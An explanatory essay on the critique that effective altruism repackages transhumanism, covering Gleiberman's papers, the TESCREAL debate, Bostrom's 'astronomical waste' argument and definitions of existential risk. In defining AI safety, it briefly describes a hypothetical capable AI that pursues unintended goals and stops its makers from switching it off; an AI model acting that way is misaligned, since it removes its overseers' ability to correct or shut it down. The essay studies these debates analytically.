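# The critique that effective altruism repackages transhumanism, and its account of AI and biosecurity agendas

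## What the critique says and the terms it uses

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research project that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. In April 2023 Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argued in *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better* that EA is a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and restricted intelligence. She says that EA's leaders and funders warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, and that these warnings direct policy and research money toward building those same technologies.

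The document is a draft chapter, with about thirteen pages of argument, that Antwerp's Institute of Development Policy issued as a working paper. The institute uses that series to publish findings quickly, "even in a less than fully polished form", and the chair of its research commission vets each paper, which is a lighter check than peer review. Gleiberman's companion paper from the same month, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), was peer reviewed, and she thanks two anonymous referees in it. It is a descriptive account of how the movement talks to newcomers and to committed members. Nearly everything she says about warnings, governance and research money is in the draft chapter, which was not peer reviewed.

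Gleiberman describes both of her 2023 papers as part of a larger, forthcoming study. There was no trace of that study at her institute by late November 2026, when the University of Antwerp's *Doctoral research* page listed her under neither the institute's current doctorates nor its finished ones. She may have taken the project elsewhere. For now, readers have to judge the argument on the two papers.

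### The terms

Transhumanists hope for indefinitely long lives, minds that run on computers, and machines cleverer than any person. For example, Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned to cure ageing, argued in 2006 that over 100,000 people die every day of causes that young people almost never die of, so helping to cure ageing saves more lives than anything else a person could do. Definitions of transhumanism differ. The *Transhumanism* entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, limits the term to advocacy of human-enhancement technologies. *Transhumanism* (2022), an encyclopedia entry by the anthropologist Abou Farman, treats ideas about the mind as more central than improvements to the body. Gleiberman's companion paper uses the broadest definition, which includes advocacy of AI, prediction markets and the colonisation of space. A good deal of effective altruism is transhumanist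 almost from the start by her definition, but much less of it is by the Forum's, so some of the dispute is only about what the word means.

Effective altruism is best known for GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities by lives saved or improved per dollar and has long recommended malaria nets. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) reports that in 2018 GiveWell claimed to have steered more than $140 million to the charities it favours. Effective altruists also rank whole causes by asking how large a problem is, how far extra effort could solve it, and how few people already work on it. The same questions can lead someone to prioritise AI over poverty if they think that AI might kill everybody and that hardly anyone is trying to prevent it. The movement's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient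 Giving, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

*The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, who defines longtermism as the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is "a key moral priority of our time". Ozy Brennan, who defends effective altruists in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, illustrates concern for future people with drivers who pay more for petrol now so that an island stays above water a century from now. Most people accept some reasoning of that sort. Longtermists extend it over thousands, millions or even billions of years, in which far more people could live than are alive today. Calling the long-term future *a* key priority leaves room for malaria nets, but Gleiberman also finds a version in the movement that calls it *the* key priority, which leaves very little room for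 them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its ...". An asteroid that kills everyone is a clear example. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would also count, even though humanity would survive it. The critics focus mostly on the word "potential".

AI safety is work that aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Effective altruists usually mean harm from a very capable system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend and, unlike an ordinary program, prevents them from switching it off and repairing it. Alignment is the work of getting systems to pursue the intended goals. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) objects to reserving the word "safety" for extinction risk, on the grounds that discrimination is also a safety matter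 to someone facing a discriminatory system used by the police.

Biosecurity means protecting people from dangerous organisms, whether these come from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack. A typical example is stopping somebody from releasing an engineered virus. What counts as biosecurity is disputed. Open Philanthropy has funded work at Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as biosecurity, while Gleiberman cites the same grants as funding to develop new biotechnology.

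### The argument, step by step

Gleiberman does not number her steps. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

1. Longtermism descends from transhumanism. Gleiberman traces EA's founders to an online circle of the mid-2000s around Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and a few others, and maintains that the practical programme has hardly changed since: superhuman AI, space settlement, enhancement, digital minds. As a quick check she suggests comparing the goals of the Extropians, a libertarian group of transhumanists, as they stood in 1988 and 2003, with the projects that the FTX Future Fund, an EA grant-maker, promoted in 2022.

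2. The idea of existential risk carries transhumanist values. If losing humanity's potential is a catastrophe, somebody has to say what the potential consists of. Bostrom's answer includes "technological maturity", his term for productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. A peaceful world that never gets there has then failed. Bostrom told the *Washington Post* in 2015 that "it would be a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed".

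3. Poverty relief serves as the public entrance. People come to pay for malaria nets. Those who become more involved hear that saving the most lives means protecting the whole future, above all from AI and other new technologies.

4. Warnings protect the technologies they are about. It is hard to accuse people of blind optimism about AI when they talk constantly about its dangers, and the remedy they propose is safe AI, which is still AI. Gleiberman's word for this is inoculation.

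5. Hypothetical futures become policy problems. For the slide from "this might happen" to "governments must act now" Gleiberman borrows two terms from other scholars, speculative ethics and anticipatory governance. Apocalyptic language adds the urgency.

6. Money, staff and rules follow. Young effective altruists take jobs in AI and biotechnology, funders pay researchers who promise safe versions of both, and the subject climbs political agendas. Gleiberman's most familiar example is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy granted to OpenAI in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and, as she tells it, set off a race across the industry to build larger models.

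Some of these steps could be wrong without undermining the others. Even if longtermists reached their views without any help from transhumanists, warnings about AI could still draw talent and money into AI, and officials could still spend their limited attention on remote scenarios. A fully accurate history would not show what a grant does today, because people often keep their teachers' vocabulary but drop their aims. Anyone can look for the values inside "existential risk" in its definition, without knowing the history.

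The claim about poverty relief is also separable. A movement might speed up AI just as effectively whether it told newcomers about AI on their first evening or after a year. Only the Trojan horse comparison depends on the poverty relief claim, because a Trojan horse has to look like something else from outside.

Gleiberman's argument is most vulnerable on the warnings, because its conclusion requires that they promote the technology on balance. If they slow it down or lead governments to restrict it, the conclusion would be backwards even if the history, the definition and the recruitment story were all true. Grant records alone can't settle this, because they only show who paid whom, and it takes a further argument to show that funding safety research sped up AI. Gleiberman argues that alignment research and research on making systems more capable are a "good cop/bad cop routine" with the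 same goal, AI that can do whatever a human mind can. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether she is right.

### Three readings of the thesis

Gleiberman states her thesis at different strengths in different places, and a reply that works against one version may miss another completely.

On the weak reading, effective altruists and transhumanists have shared origins and some shared aims, which hardly anybody denies. Brennan, who is replying to other critics and disagrees with their conclusions, grants that several Silicon Valley camps share certain assumptions: that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to shape the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. But Brennan denies that accepting one of these ideas means accepting the rest, and says that many effective altruists worry about advanced AI but have no interest in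 transhumanism.

The middle reading adds that the origins still shape the agenda, whatever anyone intends. Several of Gleiberman's remarks fit this reading and no stronger one. She notes that the movement contains many people with diverse views. She writes that its work amounts to advocacy for new technologies even if many members "fail to fully acknowledge this", that its investments in AI safety seem to speed up harms "even if inadvertently", and that one researcher's work serves employers regardless of his ethical intentions. These claims can be true without a plot, but they need evidence that the movement's origins make a difference today, for instance that people with the same concern for future generations but a different intellectual background would fund other things.

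Gleiberman's abstract makes the strong version of the claim, that leaders and funders "aim to naturalize" transhumanism by presenting it as the next stage of foreign aid. This is a claim about intentions, so it needs evidence of them. Her closest evidence is a 2002 strategy document by the transhumanist James Hughes, who advised the movement to drop its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and to stress safety and fair distribution if it wanted public support. Hughes did recommend a change of presentation, but he was addressing transhumanists, years before effective altruism had a name, and the document can't show that MacAskill or anyone else in Oxford later followed his advice.

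Her companion paper makes it harder to defend the strong reading, that the movement disguised its AI agenda. She says there that the agenda was "hidden in plain sight", and she documents that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, has put AI and existential risk at the top of its public list of the world's most pressing problems since 2016. It is hard to call an agenda disguised when the movement describes it on its own website. More likely, the complaint is that newcomers and journalists saw the malaria nets first and looked no further, which is a fair but smaller complaint.

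### The other critics and those who answer

The critics closest to Gleiberman make overlapping arguments with different emphases. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and Émile Torres, an intellectual historian and former longtermist, group transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. They coined the term in 2023, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL* page. Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York who earlier wrote *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, reverses the usual chronology. "Longtermism comes before not after EA", she said in a public talk in April 2026, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. She also said there that effective altruism "wasn't AI-oriented" at the beginning but grew out of conversations about AI, which puts her nearer to the middle reading than to the Trojan horse reading. Carla Zoe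 Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), write as existential risk researchers who want their own field to change its methods.

Effective altruists and their sympathisers respond mainly to what the critique says about the movement's motives. As Brennan points out, all social movements raise money, advise governments and avoid needless controversy, and none of this is evidence of a conspiracy. AI safety researchers have a more direct stake, because the critique claims that warnings about AI and the safety work they do for a living help to build the technology.

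Independent scholars form a smaller group, and they have conducted interviews. Taillandier and colleagues draw on dozens of interviews with effective altruists, transhumanists and existential risk researchers. They agree with Gleiberman that the movement tries to direct research and reshape whole fields of expertise. Gleiberman finds a single transhumanist agenda presented as effective altruism, but they find disagreement about what philanthropy is for, with some people hoping for disruptive breakthroughs and others for steady, expert-led progress. They treat the shift from global poverty to AI as part of that unresolved disagreement. Apolline Taillandier, the lead author, had commented on an earlier version of Gleiberman's working paper.

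## The historical link between transhumanists and effective altruists

### From the Extropians to the World Transhumanist Association

In 1988 two graduate students in California, Max O'Connor and T.O. Morrow, founded the journal *Extropy*, from which organised transhumanism grew. O'Connor had been a pioneer of cryonics in England, freezing dead people in the hope that later doctors can revive them. He renamed himself Max More as a reminder to keep improving. His followers, the Extropians, wanted unlimited lifespans, greater intelligence and expansion into space, all without state interference. In a poll of their email list in early 2002, 56 per cent described themselves as libertarians or anarchists. These details come from *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), a history by James Hughes, a fellow transhumanist who disliked the Extropians' politics. He reports that the Extropians sometimes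 discussed how new technologies could end in catastrophe, but generally dismissed the dangers as fixable or worth risking.

Nick Bostrom, then a young Swedish philosopher, organised the World Transhumanist Association for people who shared the Extropians' hopes without their politics. Hughes dates this to 1997 and Crary to 1998. Bostrom and several dozen others began drafting a Transhumanist Declaration in 1998. They wrote that it would be tragic if "ill-motivated technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions" kept people from the benefits of technology, and also tragic if a disaster or war involving advanced technologies wiped out intelligent life. They committed themselves to the well-being of all sentient creatures, including animals and any artificial minds. Hughes presumes this commitment came from David Pearce, a British utilitarian who helped with the drafting. In a companion FAQ, they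 answered the complaint that transhumanism distracts people from poverty by saying that transhumanists should work on both and that new technology would make poverty easier to end.

By 1999, transhumanist documents therefore contained much of what later sounded like effective altruism, including impartial concern for all sentient beings, worry about extinction, and a ready answer for people who ask about the poor.

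### What Hughes advised in 2002

The transhumanists had serious opponents by then. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* for a worldwide ban on research into technologies that might copy themselves out of control. Campaigners were fighting cloning and genetically modified crops. Hughes thought the Extropians would lose this fight because they had nothing to offer people who worried about safety or fairness.

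*The Politics of Transhumanism* closes by proposing public regulation as the remedy. It argues that trade unions object less to automation when their members can count on retraining and a safety net, and that neighbours object less to a power plant when a government agency checks it. People would likewise accept expensive life-extension treatments more readily if the state subsidised them. Democratic policy could calm the public, "slowing innovation in the short term, but facilitating it in the long term".

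That last remark is better evidence for Gleiberman than the passages she quotes from the same document, because in it Hughes recommends caution as a way of getting more technology. But he was thinking of safety as a regulator does when asking whether a drug is safe, and most of his advice concerns subsidy and equal access. Bostrom and his colleagues had also put the worry about extinction in the Declaration more than three years earlier, so it didn't originate with Hughes.

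Hughes gave the advice openly. Under the heading *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2002) invited the whole Extropian email list to comment on an earlier version, and told them that using government to address equity and safety would help transhumanists attract a larger audience. Anders Sandberg (2002), in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, called it an important paper but disagreed with its conclusions. Sandberg was one of the main influences on the Declaration, so the advice was not a plan that the people around Bostrom had all agreed on. Hughes also seems to have believed what he recommended, even though he saw that it would broaden transhumanism's appeal. Nine months earlier, in *Why democratic transhumanism* (2001), he had defended liberty, equality and solidarity as means to a full human life and as things many people value in themselves.

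### Two ways of asking for money

Gleiberman coined the word "transhumanitarianism" for transhumanist aims presented as a humanitarian mission to save lives, and she divides it into two branches.

In the life-saving branch, the new technology is itself the aid. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2002 the institute asked readers, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Its staff proposed smarter-than-human AI as a direct solution to cancer, AIDS and world hunger. De Grey made a similar appeal for research on ageing in 2006. When asked whether feeding the starving was more urgent, he answered that curing ageing would provide more years of healthy life, and that putting present hunger first denied the value of people who will live later.

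This is recognisably how effective altruists came to reason. De Grey compares a hungry child with an ageing pensioner by counting healthy years, and tells the donor where the money goes furthest. He lacked evidence about the effect of a donation, because nobody could run a trial on a machine that nobody knew how to build. Somebody who pays for malaria nets can look up trials in which fewer children died in villages that had nets.

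Fundraisers in the existential-risk branch ask for money to prevent a catastrophe, including one that the hoped-for technology might cause. The branch's central text is Bostrom's 2003 argument that lowering the chance of extinction matters far more than reaching the stars sooner. Gleiberman thinks this was the cleverer approach, because de Grey and the early Singularity Institute still sounded like enthusiasts and critics could attack them for it. She notes that Yudkowsky's circle soon switched from talking about creating a "Friendly AI" to talking about "AI safety".

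The dates don't fit the idea that transhumanists turned to risk because the optimistic appeal had failed. The Declaration mentioned extinction in the late 1990s, and Bostrom published his first paper on existential risk in 2002, the same year as the Singularity Institute's appeal and four years before de Grey's. The optimistic and risk-focused branches grew at the same time. The risk-focused branch later did much better, and Gleiberman may be right about why, but its success doesn't show that anybody planned it as a disguise.

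### The personal links

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both Oxford philosophers, launched Giving What We Can in 2009, asking people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours followed in 2011. Late that year, the people running the two organisations voted to name their joint parent body the Centre for Effective Altruism.

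Gleiberman writes that effective altruism's main intellectual architects were all "directly or peripherally involved in transhumanism". That description could cover anything from running a transhumanist society to reading a blog, so each link needs to be examined separately.

The strongest link is between Ord and Bostrom. In 2006, three years before Giving What We Can was founded, they published *The Reversal Test* in the philosophy journal *Ethics*. Bostrom and Ord ask people who object to a treatment that would make humans more intelligent whether it would be better to make humans less intelligent. Most objectors say no. They then need to explain why the present level of intelligence happens to be the best one, and if they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect them of favouring whatever already exists. The test can be applied to many subjects, but its main target in the paper is opposition to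 human enhancement, the central transhumanist cause on any definition. So one of the two founders of effective altruism had argued in print for a transhumanist conclusion, alongside the most prominent transhumanist philosopher, before the movement existed.

It is harder to show that Ord founded Giving What We Can to raise money for AI or human enhancement. The original pledge covered only help for people in developing countries, and the organisation didn't open it to other causes until 2014. For the first five years, donations to AI or enhancement didn't count towards the pledge.

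Yudkowsky's blogs are a looser connection. Crary points out that he was writing about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill adopted the name. The post she links to, *Scope Insensitivity*, discusses a survey in which people offered roughly the same sum to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil. Yudkowsky concludes that an effective altruist has to pay attention to the number of birds and not only to the picture of one struggling. This describes the movement's outlook well and has nothing to do with AI. Crary adds that Ord was active on one of the blogs by 2009 and so "would have been aware" of the route from rationalism to doing good. That is a reasonable guess about what Ord had read, but it doesn't show what persuaded him.

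Gleiberman cites Jason Matheny's 2006 paper *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* among transhumanist texts, and a futurist website did host it. But Matheny trained in public health, and his paper applied a health economist's method, cost per year of life saved, to preventing extinction. He was bringing the approach of aid evaluation to existential risk before effective altruism had a name.

Utilitarians on Felicifia, an online forum of the same period, applied their shared moral theory in debates about animals, poverty and the far future. People could have come to effective altruism through such a forum whether or not they cared about enhancement.

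### The other parents

Effective altruists usually trace their movement to Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that it is wrong to walk past a drowning child to save one's clothes, and that distance makes no moral difference. If so, well-off people ought to give much more to the distant poor. Singer left open which charities deserve the money. By the early 2000s, development economists had begun to answer that question by running randomised trials of aid programmes. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, set up GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with such evidence. The Extropians influenced neither Singer's argument nor the trials.

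These origins also weaken Crary's claim that effective altruism drew its fundraising power from its ties to AI. That is true of some institutes, such as those the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found. But Moskovitz's fortune, the largest behind the movement, came in through GiveWell, and Open Philanthropy grew out of his partnership with GiveWell.

Utilitarianism further complicates the history. In a footnote, Gleiberman quotes the philosopher J.J.C. Smart, who in 1973 called it "temporally parochial" to value future generations less than the present one, and she cites Derek Parfit's 1984 work on the same subject. Both wrote before the first issue of *Extropy*. If Pearce brought a utilitarian ethic to the transhumanists and Singer brought one to the effective altruists, the two movements would resemble each other in some ways even without any contact. In 2002 Hughes was already discussing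 Singer as a left-wing thinker whose ideas a more democratic transhumanism could use.

Effective altruists and transhumanists may share an idea because one group got it from the other, or because both got it from utilitarianism. The best evidence of direct influence is therefore a shared idea that utilitarianism can't explain. Concern for future people is weak evidence, because any utilitarian might have it. A conviction that superhuman AI is coming, or that digital minds could fill the galaxy, is much stronger evidence, because neither Singer's drowning-child argument nor trials of malaria nets lead to it. Those ideas reached effective altruists from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the people around them, so Gleiberman is right about this part of the history.

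Crary's argument that longtermism came before effective altruism rests on the same documents. She says that Bostrom rewrote transhumanist ideas for academic philosophers between 1998 and 2003, that MacAskill introduced the word "longtermism" in 2017, and that he and Ord then published successful books on the subject that leave out transhumanism. Torres, who agrees with her on most other points, puts effective altruism first and says that effective altruists realised in the early 2010s how many people the future might hold. Both can be right, because Crary dates the argument and Torres dates the movement's adoption of it. Crary's dates rule out the possibility that effective altruists reasoned their way from malaria to AI unaided. They are compatible with people joining to fight poverty and later being persuaded by Bostrom's argument.

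### The TESCREAL bundle

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres (2024) trace this history back before the Extropians. They ask why so many companies treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do more or less any mental task, as an obvious goal. They argue that the values behind this goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that the eugenicists' prejudices about race, class and disability are still widespread among the people building AGI.

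The acronym TESCREAL lists seven ideologies in roughly the order they appeared. The first four are transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that self-improving machines will suddenly transform the world) and cosmism (a vision of humans merging with technology and spreading through the universe). The last three are rationalism (the movement around Yudkowsky's blogs), effective altruism and longtermism.

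Before the joint paper came out, Torres argued in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the seven ideologies should be treated as one bundle because each grew out of earlier ones and the same people helped shape several of them. Torres compares them to a sprawl of suburbs with no clear borders, and says all seven share a hope that technology will bring abundance, immortality and trillions of people living among the stars.

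The evidence of a link to eugenics starts with Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Decades later, Bostrom listed among existential risks the possibility that less intellectual people would have more children and humanity would become "less brainy but more fertile". Torres also cites a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian list. Bostrom apologised for it in 2023 but, according to Torres, did not withdraw what he had said about race and intelligence.

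How much this proves depends on what "eugenics" means. Early twentieth-century eugenicists had people sterilised by force. Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", a term for leaving the choice of enhancements to individuals and parents. People who think coercion was the main evil will see a break between the two. Others think the evil lay in ranking human beings by their supposed quality, so they will see continuity and regard Bostrom's remark about fertility as a fair example of it.

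Hughes describes an episode that supports both views, since it shows that transhumanist ideas attracted some racists and that the main transhumanist organisation rejected them. In 2000 he revealed that a neo-Nazi website had joined a ring of linked transhumanist sites. Some participants sympathised with the site's owner in his attacks on political correctness, although most abhorred his Nazism. The man who ran the ring was unwilling to expel a member, so he dissolved the ring. In early 2002 the World Transhumanist Association voted that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism.

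A simpler weakness is that Torres defines "TESCREAList" in two different ways in the same article, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". A person who gives to malaria charities through effective altruism and also believes in protecting future generations is a TESCREAList by the second definition but not by the first. The alarming descriptions of the worldview fit people who meet the first definition, but the second covers far more people. Torres concedes that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views.

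### Replies to the bundle

Brennan distinguishes what people believe from what they have to take for granted to have a particular argument. A medieval peasant who listened to Republicans and Democrats would notice how much they agree on, including that citizens choose their leaders by voting, that they may criticise them, and that the same laws apply to everyone. "Liberal democracy" would be a useful name for these shared assumptions, but the peasant would be badly wrong to conclude that the two parties wanted the same things. Brennan accepts that the TESCREAL label similarly helps outsiders name shared assumptions, because people in Silicon Valley often don't notice their own.

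Torres's own life is a small example of how loosely a person's associations and beliefs can be connected. Torres, who now opposes the whole TESCREAL bundle, told R.U. Sirius in the interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* about writing a critique of transhumanism as a second published paper and only afterwards becoming a sort of transhumanist.

Hughes disputes the acronym as well. On Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), he and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, discussed what is wrong with it and what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" might be. He had already made a case against a single bundle in his 2002 history, where he maintained that the core transhumanist ideas can combine with any secular politics and cited libertarians, social democrats, socialist feminists and a few fascists as examples. If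 he was right, we can infer very little about what someone wants a government to do from the fact that they are a transhumanist. Gebru and Torres could reply that the versions with money behind them come mostly from one part of that range. That may be so, but it would be a finding about who has the money, and the shared ancestry would add nothing to it.

### What an origin can show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. If a smoke-alarm salesman tells a family that smoke alarms save lives, his commission doesn't make the claim false. The same reasoning protects the critics of effective altruism. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, gives them a disreputable ancestry that runs from royalist religious polemics through romantic reactionaries to the anti-globalisation protests of the 1990s. Nobody should think less of Gebru's arguments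 for that. Brennan also credits Bostrom with a view that Torres may share, that people should avoid developing technologies with an outsized risk of harm. Learning that Bostrom held this view first would be a poor reason to give it up.

One of the best arguments in the TESCREAL paper is a serious objection to AGI that does not depend on any historical link to eugenics. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, Gebru and Torres observe that engineers can test a system built for a specific use, but nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks.

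A belief's origins do bear on whether it is true when people have taken it on trust. In the 2002 poll that Hughes cites, Extropians expected the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future to come, on average, in 2017. Someone who expected superhuman AI only because Extropians did had good reason to ask how they knew. That reason loses its force once there is independent evidence, such as what AI systems can do. Moral intuitions are more open to doubt because no experiment can check them. More than 80 per cent of the Extropians in the poll were male and over half were under thirty. If only people from a group like that had been thrilled by the prospect of a galaxy full of digital minds, outsiders would be right to discount their enthusiasm. The same doubt hardly applies to the belief that future people matter equally, which Smart reached by a different route.

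An origin is better evidence about motives, but still weak. *The Reversal Test* shows what Ord thought about enhancement in 2006. A critic would need letters, plans or decisions from the years in question to show that he was still working for it in 2009, or that MacAskill ever was, and that aim would have to explain them better than the obvious one of helping the poor.

Ageing is a useful case for understanding effective altruism's present agenda, because the movement's different intellectual sources would give different advice about it. De Grey's appeal closely fits the movement's own way of ranking causes: ageing kills a huge number of people, few people work on it, and he claims that research could solve it. If effective altruism had simply inherited the transhumanist programme, it should have put ageing near the top. Open Philanthropy has funded some ageing research, but ageing never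 became a leading cause, whereas AI did. The historical link is compatible with either side's explanation. Gleiberman can answer that warnings about AI made better publicity, while effective altruists would say that they compared the two causes and thought AI more urgent.

Yudkowsky is the other good test because he has been part of every stage of this history since the Extropian list. His institute once raised money to build superhuman AI, but he now wants governments to stop anyone from building it, by air strikes on data centres if necessary. Torres reports that when someone asked him how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent it, he replied that enough people must survive to leave "a chance of reaching the stars someday". He still holds the hope for the distant future that he shared with the Extropians, even though his policy on AI is close to the opposite of theirs.

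## The "astronomical waste" argument and what counts as an existential risk

In a seven-page paper for the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003, Bostrom set out the argument behind Yudkowsky's hope of reaching the stars.

### Lives lost per second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that an advanced civilisation could support people with the starlight that now goes unused, so the longer humanity delays settling space, the fewer of those people will live. To estimate how many, he assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. He borrows one estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and another that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁷. Dividing the first by the second gives 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, or 10³⁸ in the supercluster. If each of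 them lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for every second.

Bostrom gives a second estimate for readers who doubt that a computer program could be a person. If ten billion biological humans lived around each star, every second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion lives lost. His argument therefore depends on settling space but not on digital minds. Gleiberman quotes the sentence that contains both figures but cuts the smaller one, so her readers could easily think that the argument requires digital minds.

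The argument also depends on moral assumptions. The main one, which philosophers call the total view, is that creating an extra happy person is good in itself, and that the trillionth such person adds as much as the first. Somebody who thinks an outcome can only be good if it is good for someone will see no loss in a star with nobody around it. Bostrom also assumes that people count equally whenever they live. Readers who care about friendship, noble character or beauty, and not only pleasure, reach the same conclusion, provided that more lives containing those things are better than fewer.

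### From "hurry" to "safety first"

Bostrom argues that philanthropists should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though these numbers seem to favor speed. A delay loses only the years of the delay, while a disaster that prevents settlement altogether loses everything. He estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

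He doesn't show his working, but a simple calculation produces the figure. Suppose that the settled future would last T years, each as good as the last, and that humanity will almost certainly get there. A delay of d years loses d/T of the total value. One more percentage point of probability gains a hundredth of it. The two are equal when d = T/100, so a future of a billion years justifies a wait of ten million. (If humanity has only an even chance of getting there, the acceptable wait doubles.)

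The answer is therefore only as large as the future.

| How long the future lasts | Delay worth one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| 1 million years, roughly the span of a typical mammal species | 10,000 years |
| 10,000 years, the average if every century brings a 1 per cent risk of extinction | 100 years |
| 600 years, the average if every century brings a risk of one in six | 6 years |

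Ord puts existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, though he doesn't expect the danger to stay that high. The argument yields millions of years only if one believes that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be very safe afterwards. Discounting also shrinks the number. If each year matters 0.1 per cent less than the one before, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth about ten years, even if the future is endless.

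Waiting to settle space also carries risk. If humanity faces a 1 per cent risk of extinction every century while it waits, a hundred years of waiting cancels the percentage point gained by the delay. So even a total utilitarian who expects a billion good years has reason to accept a delay of decades for that percentage point, but not of millions of years.

According to Gleiberman, transhumanists believe that delaying these technologies consigns potential people to non-existence. That is a fair account of the first half of Bostrom's paper, but in the second half Bostrom ranks the loss from delay far below the loss from failure. Other writers have followed the second half. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase now usually mean the loss from humanity never expanding, rather than from expanding late.

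Bostrom's abstract offers better support for Gleiberman. It defines the safety of technological development as "the probability that colonization will eventually occur", which few people would guess from the word "safety". An aircraft engineer who talks about safety means only that the passengers survive.

### Survival that counts as failure

A year earlier, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had divided existential disasters into four groups, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but people never become posthuman, by which he means far cleverer, stronger and longer-lived. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is one that gradually loses nearly everything we value. Three of the four definitions mention posthumanity, and only a bang is defined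 as extinction.

Some crunches are disasters by anybody's standards, such as a collapse into a primitive society that never recovers. Others need not hurt anyone, and Bostrom's examples include a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and halts progress for good, and a future in which the technology turns out to be too difficult. He thought a crunch much less likely than a bang, and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking.

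Bostrom later reworded the definition to cover the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". The Forum post *Existential risk is badly named* says that longtermists usually take such development to mean technological maturity. It separates "extinction risks" from "stagnation risks" and points out that they need different kinds of support. Almost any ethical view gives a reason to prevent extinction, but how much stagnation matters depends on what someone finds desirable and how desirable they find it.

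Under this definition, if technological maturity requires superhuman AI, then people who never build it have lost their potential, even if they live happily for a million years. The word "permanently" excludes a fifty-year pause or a ban that a later generation can lift, but a ban that lasted forever would belong in the same category as an asteroid that kills everyone. Definitions like this are part of what Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk.

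### How far effective altruists accepted this

Gleiberman quotes three writers to show that effective altruists took over this way of thinking. They are not equally good evidence.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the clearest example. In a footnote to a 2018 research update, he wrote that never building AGI would be "a tragedy comparable (on an astronomical scale) to AGI wiping us out". He fully accepts the value at stake, but he doesn't want to rush. He now joins Yudkowsky in wanting a worldwide ban of unlimited duration on developing superintelligence, though Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reads them as still wanting humanity to build it after a very long delay. This is consistent with believing the 2003 argument and thinking the risk is enormous.

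Jess Whittlestone wrote an introduction to the long-term future for the movement's main website in 2017. In a footnote, she says that failing to reach technological maturity may not sound very awful but "is also classed as threatening the future of humanity". Gleiberman notes that the remark comes with an annotated quotation from Bostrom. From the wording, Whittlestone seems to be explaining Bostrom's use of a term, so the footnote shows that his definition reached the movement's readers, but not that she shared his values.

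Dickens (2020), *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, contains one of the most transhumanist passages in the literature of effective altruism. It lists outcomes that would waste humanity's potential, including never leaving the solar system and never filling the universe with "maximally flourishing beings", who probably wouldn't look much like humans. The list does not include a failure to build AI. Dickens treats these futures as distinct from existential catastrophes and says that each is bad only if one accepts some controversial philosophical premise. Dickens also guesses that an extra hour or dollar still does more good when it goes to reducing existential risk, and reports that friends who worked on existential risk tended to dismiss disappointing futures as too unlikely.

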